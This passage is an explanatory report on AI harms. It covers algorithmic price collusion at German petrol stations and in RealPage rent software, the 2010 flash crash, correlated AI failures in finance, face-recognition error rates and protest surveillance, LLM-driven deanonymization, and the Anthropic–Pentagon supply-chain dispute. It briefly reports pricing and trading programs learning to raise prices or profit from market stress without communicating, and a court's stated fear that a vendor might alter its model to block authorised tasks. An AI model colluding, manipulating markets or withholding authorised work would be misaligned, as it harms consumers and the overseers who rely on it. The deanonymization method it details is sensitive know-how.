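The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for abrupt changes in stations' pricing behaviour. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software arrived. Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, for instance because they expect local margins to rise. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at brand headquarters, which affect a station but depend little on local conditions.

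In the working-paper version, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adopting pricing software raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had competitors. If the software had just been better at judging demand, stations with no competitors should have gained too. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did. This is what one would expect if the software weakened competition, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred adoption from prices and couldn't inspect the programs. The harm to each driver was small, since a station's margin is a minor part of the pump price and a 28% increase probably comes to a few cents a litre.

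Competition law handles this badly. In the United States, as *Learning to Charge More* explains, high prices set by programs that never communicate are generally lawful, because there is no agreement to prosecute. The best-known American case concerned shared data instead. It was brought against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states alleged that landlords supplied confidential data, which the software used to align rents across competing buildings. Landlords could have done the same damage with a shared spreadsheet if enough of them had used it.

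RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. Under the terms reported in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, its software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and the company may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price decreases. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025). The company maintains that its data pushed rents down (The Real Deal, 2025).

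The court approved the settlement in May 2026, although the summary of MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval preliminary. A judge then issued a final consent judgment against LivCor, one of the landlords, as Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) reported in July. The settlement did not end a separate class action in Tennessee, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*. Because both companies settled, the government's case against them ended without a ruling on whether the software had raised rents.

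### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Overpriced petrol and rent harm households gradually. Trading programs can do damage much faster because they react to one another's trades in fractions of a second.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, investors in US markets were already nervous about government debt in Europe. A mutual fund company wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

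That rule is flawed because volume doesn't measure how many people want to buy. If traders exchange 50,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 100,000 a minute, the program sells 9,000, although no new buyer has arrived.

The joint report by staff of the two US market regulators, available through the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), describes what happened next. All times are p.m. New York time.

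- At 2:32 the program began to sell. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions only briefly, bought many of the contracts at first and then started selling too.
- Between 2:41 and 2:44 the futures fell by about 3%. Other traders who had bought futures sold the underlying shares to balance their positions, which carried the fall into the stock market.
- By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained in the E-mini market, less than 1% of the level that morning. In the previous 15 seconds the price had dropped another 1.7%.
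- At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover.
- Individual shares went on falling. Accenture, a large consulting firm, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, according to the exchange operator CME Group.
- By about 3:00 most shares had returned to sensible prices. In the previous 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities had taken place at prices at least 60% away from where they had stood at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled them.

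At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at one of the regulators, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Prosecutors later alleged that a London trader, Navinder Sarao, had also contributed, and charged him with placing large orders that he meant to cancel in order to mislead other traders. None of the programs involved was sophisticated by today's standards, and the selling program was hardly AI. They were dangerous because each responded to the others faster than a person could step in.

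A five-second pause stopped the fall in the futures because it gave people who were willing to buy at those prices time to place orders. The existing circuit breakers, which halt the whole stock market after a large fall, had not triggered on 6 May because they required a drop of 10%. Regulators have since lowered the first threshold to 7%. They also introduced pauses for single shares, and later price bands that block trades too far from a share's recent average.

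These rules have worked reasonably well. The market-wide breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and markets reopened each time. But on 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts in individual shares and funds made it harder for traders to work out what assets were worth. A halt gives traders time to correct an error, but it can't help much if they have a good reason to keep selling when the market reopens, such as needing money to pay their debts.

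### When firms make the same mistake

In the 2010 flash crash, trading programs that followed different rules disrupted the market by reacting to one another. A newer concern is that many firms will use the same AI models, or models trained on the same data, and so make the same mistakes at the same time.

Suppose each of two investment firms has to sell £1 billion of bonds on any day when its risk model is wrong. Buyers can absorb £1 billion in a day, but £2 billion causes a crash. Each firm has its own model, each model is wrong on 5% of days, and the errors are independent. Both firms then sell on 0.25% of days, or one trading day in 400.

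Now both firms switch to the same model, which is wrong on only 1% of days. Each firm makes a fifth as many errors as before, but both now make them on the same days. The crash therefore comes on 1% of days, which is four times as often, even though each firm's model is more accurate.

The models don't have to be identical for this to happen. If each is wrong with probability *p* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

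chance that both are wrong = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two different models are each wrong on 2% of days and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on about 1% of days. Industry members noted in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) that failures can be correlated between firms even where their models differ. Checking that banks buy from different vendors is therefore not enough to rule out simultaneous failures.

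The Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) compares this danger to the 2008 financial crisis, when a shared misjudgement of risk helped inflate a debt bubble. It adds that trading models could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It also warns about ordinary technical failures. In July 2024 a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike caused computer failures around the world and interrupted some banking and payment services. A bank that depends on a single AI supplier could lose service just as suddenly, along with all the supplier's other customers.

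Financial firms already depend on outside suppliers for much of their AI. In a 2026 survey by two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). A Chinese news report on the survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), adds that three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms listed. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the outside systems they used, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety. The sample was small, with about 100 firms completing the whole survey.

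### How close finance is to an AI crisis

Firms have been much slower to let AI trade by itself. In the same survey, 80% had deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. 凤凰网 reports that Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citadel and Bridgewater forbid AI to make trading decisions on its own.

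The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, had reached a similar view earlier in the year. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in a way that would endanger the system, but judged the risk likely to grow, perhaps quickly. One reason is that a firm deciding whether to deploy an agent has no incentive to consider the losses a sharper market fall would cause everyone else. The Bank has since been simulating how agents might herd, all buying or selling together, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

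International bodies have said much the same with less data. People in the industry told the International Monetary Fund that herding and concentration were the top risks if generative AI spread through capital markets. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, reported in October 2025 that efforts to monitor AI in finance were still at an early stage. Because many regulators have barely started to look, the lack of alarming findings is only moderately reassuring.

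Experiments with AI traders have had mixed results. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs came to manipulate prices without communicating, much as Calvano and colleagues' programs did when pricing goods. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated classic laboratory studies of herding, with language models as the traders. The models copied other traders less than people had and relied more on their private information. If that carried over to real markets, AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles.

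This result might not carry over to real markets, because the traders in such experiments receive different private information. In a real market, thousands of copies of one model may read the same news and reach the same conclusion without any of them copying another. The case for AI as a stabilising force is stronger where it doesn't depend on how models behave collectively. Better risk management could mean that fewer firms hold large debts when prices move against them, so fewer would have to sell in a panic. The Financial Stability Board has also suggested that AI could let fund managers tailor portfolios to each client, which would make investors' holdings less alike.

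Large coordinated sell-offs have not needed AI so far. After war broke out in the Middle East in 2026, hedge funds that held similar positions in British government bonds cut their net borrowing against them by 21%, and their selling amplified the rise in bond yields. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published that November, found that such weaknesses had made some price moves larger, but that little had spread between markets and the British financial system had been resilient. Autonomous traders sharing a model would add to this existing weakness, and would probably do the most harm in markets where investors have borrowed heavily.

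The same report describes a more immediate danger, which comes from the financing of AI data centres rather than from algorithms. Companies are borrowing very large sums to build them, through arrangements that the Bank calls increasingly "complex, circular and opaque". If the expected profits fail to appear, the losses could spread through lenders as mortgage losses did in 2008. A banking crisis on that scale would also matter politically, because far-right parties have tended to make large gains after earlier crises.

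## How face recognition finds a person, and how often it errs

Surveillance was also on Dafoe's 2017 list, and face recognition is the form of surveillance with the best public measurements. A US government institute tests the software continuously, and London's police publish counts of their scans, errors and arrests. The best software now makes very few mistakes with good photographs, but it makes more mistakes with some groups of people than others, and innocent people have gone to jail because officers treated a doubtful match as proof. Correct matches can also harm people, such as protesters whom the police identify.

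### From a photograph to a match

Every system follows much the same steps, which Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, sets out for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST):

1. The software finds a face in the picture and straightens it.
2. A neural network turns the face into a list of numbers, called a template. Its training has adjusted it so that two photographs of one person produce similar lists.
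3. The software measures how far the new template is from a stored one and converts the distance into a similarity score, which is higher for closer faces.
4. It checks the score against a threshold that the system's owner has chosen.
5. In most police systems, an officer then compares the two pictures and decides what to do.

One simple measure is the straight-line distance between two templates, *a* and *b*:

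distance = √((*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + …)

Real templates contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. A wanted man's stored template is (0.2, 0.7, 0.4), and a new photograph of him gives (0.3, 0.6, 0.4), which is 0.14 away. A stranger's photograph gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.5), which is 0.85 away from the stored template. If the system raises an alarm at any distance below 0.5, it flags the wanted man and ignores the stranger. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that each developer uses its own scale for similarity scores, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of a match.

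Detectives with a picture from a crime scene often use no threshold. They ask for the closest faces in a database, perhaps the top eight, and look through them. Such a search always produces candidates, even if the culprit is not in the database.

### Why longer lists produce more errors

A passport gate checks one traveller against one photograph, which is called verification. A camera looking for wanted people has to compare each passer-by with everyone on a watchlist, and every comparison is another chance of a false match. If *m* is the chance that two different people match and *N* is the number of people on the list, then

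chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*

Apple says a random stranger's face has about a one in a million chance of unlocking someone's phone. At the same error rate, a search of 10,000 people would produce at least one false match about 1% of the time, and a search of a million people would do so 63% of the time. A search of 12 million would produce about 12 false matches on average. These search figures are only a guide because, as NIST's *FRTE Demographics* points out, some algorithms don't compare a face with each person on the list separately.

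A stricter threshold for declaring a match can keep false alarms down, but the software will then miss more true matches. To limit false alarms to one in every 1,000 searches of a database of 12 million people, the software must mistake one person for another no more than about once in every 12 billion comparisons.

### What the NIST tests have found

Companies submit their algorithms to NIST, which tests them on photographs the developers have never seen. In NIST's largest test, the software searches police mugshots of 12 million people. The French company Idemia scored 99.88% on this test in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. A year later, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people when set to raise a false alarm in one search out of 1,000, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE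 Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).

The software has continued to improve. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in the 12-million-mugshot test. It also said it had cut its errors by more than 40% from its 2025 entry in a separate test that matches visa photographs with pictures taken at borders.

These averages hide large differences between groups of people. NIST found in 2019 that false-positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually varied by less than a factor of three. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the gaps had not closed by September 2026.

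One algorithm in Grother's slides, tested on men aged 20 to 35, wrongly matched two men from eastern Europe in about 1 of 24,000 comparisons and two from West Africa in about 1 of 1,550. By the formula above, a search against a list of 1,000 men from the same region would have a 4% chance of a false match for an eastern European and a 48% chance for a West African. Police would use a stricter threshold than this test did, but a single threshold for everybody would still expose some groups to more false matches.

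NIST's list searches, last updated in December 2025, use good visa-style photographs and a gallery of 349,746 people photographed at borders. In one example, the false-alarm rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. The make-up of the gallery accounts for some of this, because a woman is more likely to match someone falsely when the list holds many people who resemble her. The gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. Roughly adjusting for those numbers changes the gaps to about 60 times for East Asian women and 50 times for West African women. NIST also gives an example in which the rate was no more than three times that of eastern European women, so large gaps are not inevitable.

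Misses and false matches have different causes. Bad lighting can make software miss people with dark skin, and a badly placed camera can make it miss people who are very tall or short. Better photography would reduce these misses. False matches between similar-looking people occur even with excellent photographs, and NIST suggests that developers may have trained their algorithms on too few faces from some groups.

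### Why street cameras do worse

NIST attributed the low error rates in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) to mostly excellent mugshots, which an attendant took of cooperative people. Pedestrians, by contrast, look at their phones, wear hats and walk through shadows. Grother calls the range of conditions in which the software works its "capture envelope". Outside that range, the software misses more people and can also produce more false matches. For instance, when a face is only 32 by 24 pixels, two different people can get a high similarity score because the picture contains so little detail to tell them apart.

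Modern algorithms can handle far worse pictures than older ones could. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people, then searched for it with ten current algorithms and a set of difficult photographs. The algorithms ranked him first even from a picture with his head turned 90 degrees, though they missed him or matched him only weakly in a few others. By contrast, NIST limited its galleries to 48,000 images in a 2017 video test because the face images were so poor, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report reveals the difficulties of identifying faces in video images*.

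The most useful street test for London, published by Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 2023, used volunteers who walked past police cameras. The Metropolitan Police's system missed 11% of the volunteers on its watchlist, a far higher share than the best algorithms miss in NIST's mugshot tests. It falsely flagged about 1 passer-by in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and about 1 in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000.

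### London's figures

The Metropolitan Police mounts cameras on vans and lampposts and compares passing faces with a watchlist. This led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised ten false alerts, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. That is about one for every 300,000 faces.

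If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, at least 99% of the Met's alerts were correct (962 of 972). The share is higher if some correct alerts did not lead to an arrest. In the earlier example of a city with ten wanted people, only about 1% of alarms were correct, because the system's false-alarm rate was 300 times the Met's and wanted people were much rarer. They made up 1 in 100,000 people in that example, whereas the Met arrested about 1 in 3,100 of the people it scanned. If only 1 in 100,000 of the people the Met scanned had been wanted, its cameras would have raised at most about 30 correct alerts alongside the 10 false ones.

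The British Transport Police had a very different result at London railway stations. Its first 330,000 scans produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that the trial went on to scan more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, without leading directly to an arrest. At the Met's rate, that many scans would have produced about 160 arrests. The software raised hardly any false alarms in either place, so the most likely explanation is that few people on the railway's watchlist walked past, though the cameras may also have missed some.

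Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The imbalance would be insignificant only if about half the people scanned were Black, in which case chance would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time. If 40% were Black, that would happen about 1% of the time. Black people make up about 13.5% of London's population, although their share is higher in some of the places where the Met uses the cameras. The imbalance could come partly from the watchlist rather than the software, because a watchlist with many Black people on it gives Black passers-by more chances of a false match.

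Police defend the cameras mainly by pointing to the arrests. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. In a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, police arrested a man wanted for rape and a woman who had been wanted for more than 20 years, according to IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial in London*. The Met also credits the trial with a 10.5% fall in crime compared with the same months a year earlier. That fall is weak evidence that the cameras reduce crime. The force chose Croydon partly for its high crime rate, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*, and crime often falls back after an unusually bad period. A comparison with similar places that had no cameras would be more convincing.

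The Croydon cameras scanned 470,000 faces and raised one false alert. The Met plans to use permanent cameras on Oxford Street, one of London's busiest shopping streets, from December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

### When officers trust a bad match

The most serious documented errors come from searches of databases rather than live cameras. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 after face recognition picked out the wrong person. Most of those arrested were Black. Christopher Gatlin, whom police identified from a grainy photograph, spent 17 months in jail. The real number could be much higher, because police don't always tell defendants that they used the software.

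McConvey (2026) reported in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests after treating possible matches from face recognition software as grounds for arrest instead of leads to investigate. If a witness then picks the same man from a set of photographs, that choice is not an independent check, because the software selected him for looking like the culprit.

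### Identifying protesters

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of him on Telegram. The European Court of Human Rights concluded in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) that they had used face recognition to identify him from those pictures and, a week later, to find him through live cameras in the metro. Officers then arrested him, and a Russian court fined him. The European judges had to infer the use of face recognition, partly because Russian law did not require police to record it.

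Reuters reported in 2023 that Moscow police had also used the metro cameras to stop activists on their way to protests. With the cameras, officers didn't have to follow people around the city, but they first had to decide whose faces to put on the list.

Indian police used face recognition on a larger scale after riots in Delhi in February 2020, which grew out of a conflict over a new citizenship law. Amit Shah, the home minister, told parliament that software had identified more than 1,100 people by comparing footage of the violence with photographs from voter cards and driving licences. Officers would have struggled to identify so many strangers by hand, but they still had to collect the videos and establish what each person had done, since someone present at a riot may not have taken part. In 2022 Delhi's police told the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group, that they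 treated a similarity score above 80% as a positive match. This threshold is little guide to how often they were right, because a similarity score is not the probability that two images show the same person.

Such uses are not confined to authoritarian governments. Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) covers face recognition at protests, and its country examples include Brazil and the United Kingdom. A police force that builds a system to catch violent criminals can later use it at a demonstration just by changing the watchlist.

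### What the law allows

Britain has no statute specifically for live face recognition. Police rely on their general powers, within the limits of data-protection, equality and human-rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to put the cameras. A later ruling found the Metropolitan Police's use lawful, according to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, still wants the Met to stop until Parliament legislates, as SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported.

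The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places, except to

- find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent a terrorist attack or another specific and imminent threat to life;
- locate suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

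Even then, the country must have passed a law allowing it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours.

The Act allows much more when police search recorded footage. They generally need approval within 48 hours, but not for a first attempt to identify a suspect based on verifiable facts linked to an offence. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

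Recorded footage may matter more to protesters than live cameras. Delhi police searched videos after the riots, and Moscow police identified Glukhin from pictures online before they looked for him in the metro. Crow's Nest reported that in October 2026 French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters. A ban on live identification does not cover these searches, which police can begin days after a crowd disperses.

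## How governments combine records and read messages at scale

Police can use face recognition to identify people in a crowd. To find out what those people think, whom they know and what they plan, a government has to go through their messages and records. Until recently only people could do that, so secret services could collect far more than they could read. Language models have made the reading very cheap, but there is much less evidence that the models help governments find the people they are looking for.

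### The cost of attention

In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informants in a country of 16 million. That was about one full-time employee for every 180 people, but the Stasi still couldn't open every letter or listen to every call.

Governments could store messages in bulk long before computers made it practical to interpret them. Ball (2026) recalls in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that after Edward Snowden revealed the US National Security Agency's mass collection of data, Congress wanted evidence that the programme worked. The agency had spent billions of dollars but could cite only one donation of $8,500 to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab.

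A rough calculation shows how far language models have lowered the cost of reading. Suppose that

- an average message, with its share of the instructions to the model, comes to 100 tokens (the word fragments in which companies measure text);
- the model writes 20 tokens about each message, giving its topic, the opinion it expresses and whether an officer should look at it;
- the price is $0.25 per million tokens read and $2 per million written, which is what OpenAI charged for its small model GPT-5 mini in 2025.

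A million messages would then cost $25 to read and $40 to annotate, or $65 in all. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 2,800 hours, which is nearly a year and a half of full-time work.

If 16 million people each sent 40 messages a day, it would take 222,000 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week, to read them all. That is equivalent to most of the Stasi's staff and informants combined. The model could do the same work for about $42,000 a day, or $15 million a year. Even with a model that cost 20 times as much, the work would cost $300 million a year, which many governments could afford.

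These sums leave out the cost of obtaining the messages. Many apps encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, so a government has to search people's phones or infect the phones with spyware. Privacy International documents both methods and includes the US immigration agency, ICE, among its spyware cases.

### How separate records become an alert

Governments also learn a great deal from records that contain no messages at all. Combining such records from different sources is called data fusion, and it usually works like this:

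1. Phone companies, airlines, shops and roadside cameras each keep records under their own identifier, such as a phone number, a passport number, a bank card or a number plate.
2. Software links the records that belong to one person. This is easy if they share an identifier. If they don't, it can look for coincidences. A phone and a car that pass the same five checkpoints within seconds of each other are probably travelling together.
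3. The software applies rules to the combined file, or adds up points for whatever its owner considers suspicious.
4. If a rule applies or the score passes the decision threshold, an officer receives an alert with the person's name, the reason and often a last known location.
5. The officer investigates and enters the result, which becomes part of the file.

The second step takes little data. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile-phone records. But people lend each other phones and cars, and one wrong link can add a stranger's journeys to someone's file and affect every later score.

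### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The best-documented system of this kind is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. For its 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch obtained a November 2017 copy of the phone app that connects officers to the platform and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so they learned a lot about what officers saw and much less about the central system.

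Equipment at the entrance to a petrol station read the car's number plate, and the driver had to swipe an identity card. If the driver was not the car's registered owner, the platform alerted an officer, who had to find out why, choose a reason from a menu and decide whether the case was suspicious. Unusual electricity use also triggered a visit, and the menu of reasons for it included renovation, new appliances and tools with "no reasonable domestic use".

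The platform also sent officers after people whose phones had dropped off the network, people who had stayed abroad too long and relatives of people with new phone numbers. Officers checked phones for 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. At some checkpoints, machines recorded phones' identifying codes without the owners' knowledge. When someone on a list came through, the app could instruct officers to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

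Machines therefore did the tracking, compared the records and assigned the work. Human Rights Watch describes much of the system as simple conditional statements ("if a, then b"), which hardly count as AI, but the organization could not tell whether the central computers used anything more advanced.

People did nearly everything else. Officers typed in each resident's height, blood type and political affiliation. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit families regularly and watch them, and some of what the officials recorded went into the platform. Officers also questioned people and decided who seemed suspicious. One official wrote that colleagues had worked so hard for the platform that their eyes were red. The IJOP raised suspicions automatically, but staff still had to investigate them, so it produced more work than they could comfortably do.

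### What language models add

Rules like the IJOP's need structured data, such as plate numbers or dates. Before language models, software that searched ordinary writing relied heavily on keywords, which miss irony and code words and flag harmless messages, such as a film fan's post about a bomb scene. A language model can summarise a year of group chats in a page, translate them, and sort the writers by whether they support or oppose a policy. It makes mistakes, especially in languages with little training text, but it can do a first reading of material that no officer would otherwise have opened.

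Companies that sell access to language models have caught some people trying to use the models to build surveillance tools. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug and promote a program for monitoring social media. According to its promotional material, the program was meant to find discussion of Western protests about human rights in China and report it to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned more accounts, which appeared to be linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had wanted help planning a system to compare travel bookings with police records and warn of "high-risk" Uyghurs.

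In these cases people used ChatGPT to write code, proposals and publicity. OpenAI did not report that ChatGPT had carried out the surveillance, and the program in the first case seems to have run at least partly on other companies' models. A government can download a capable model and run it on its own computers, where no AI company can see what it does. The disclosures show that officials or their contractors want such tools, but they are weak evidence of how many are already in use.

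### Linking anonymous accounts to real people

Critics of a government often write under false names, and language models are good at working out who they are. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They used a language model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the rest to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly (67% of the users) and 25 wrongly, and gave no usable answer for the others, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

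A larger experiment tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. One model summarised what each user had revealed. The software turned the summaries into lists of numbers, much as face recognition does with faces, and found the 100 accounts closest to each profile. A second model read those 100 and chose the most likely match, or none, and a third checked the choice and gave it a confidence score. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of matches were correct, the method found 45.1% of the people. Without the second and third models it found 4.4%, and an older method that compared lists of attributes found 0.1%.

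Recall fell slowly as the pool of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it went from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000, and Lermen and colleagues project about 45% with a million. Recall depends much more on how much people write. When the researchers tried to match Reddit users across film forums using only their opinions of films, they correctly matched 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten, again at 90% precision.

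The recall figures are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. Anyone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page was never very worried about anonymity, and may reveal more than a careful dissident would, even after a model has removed the obvious clues. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should apply better to people who are hiding, because the method doesn't have to name a match when it has too little information.

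They also estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match in the pool, a version of the method would still find 9% of those matches at 90% precision. This estimate deserves much less weight than the others because the experiment included only 5,000 accounts with no true match. At that base rate, 90% precision allows only about one false match for every million such accounts. Even if the method made no false matches in the experiment, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6 in 10,000, in which case fewer than 2% of the matches it reported would be right. A police force that already suspects a few hundred people of running an anonymous account has a far easier task than one that wants to name every critic in the country.

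### Bought data and immigration enforcement in the United States

Democracies combine records too, and they can buy many of them. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But brokers sell location records gathered from phone apps, and agencies have taken the view that the ruling does not apply to data on the open market. The NSA acknowledged in January 2024 that it bought records of Americans' internet use without warrants. That April the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop most such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

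Commercial data can also expose who is behind an anonymous account, without any analysis of its posts. Ball points out that someone who connects a TikTok account to a shop for a discount, or logs in to a delivery service through X, may have tied that account to a real name and perhaps a home address. An agency that buys the right dataset can look up those details.

Some of the most developed American systems are used for immigration enforcement. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, meant to help the agency choose whom to deport and track each case to completion. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that another Palantir tool, ELITE, shows possible targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how likely an address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department, which collected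 them for other purposes. The steps are much the same as in Xinjiang, although American courts can still block a use of data or order a person's release.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In early 2026 the legal gap around bought data became part of a public dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department already used Anthropic's model Claude on its classified networks. In January the department asked to use the model for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of people in the United States.

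The company gave its reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but he argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble these scattered facts into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale".

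The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. It objected to a supplier deciding what the armed forces could do. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* supports that position, arguing that a company able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

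The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic said it was worried about the government buying data and having a model combine it, which is largely legal, so a promise not to break the law does not rule it out. The department also had a reasonable point, since an elected government would normally expect to set the limits on its own intelligence work.

On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts and barred other contractors from using the company on its work. Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws, and the courts have disagreed:

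- In California, Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked one designation on 27 August, as MeriTalk reported. She found that the department had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process, but said it could still choose another supplier.
- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised tasks, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The department may therefore go on removing Claude and excluding it from defence work.

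According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has overturned similar pro-government rulings three times since 2018.

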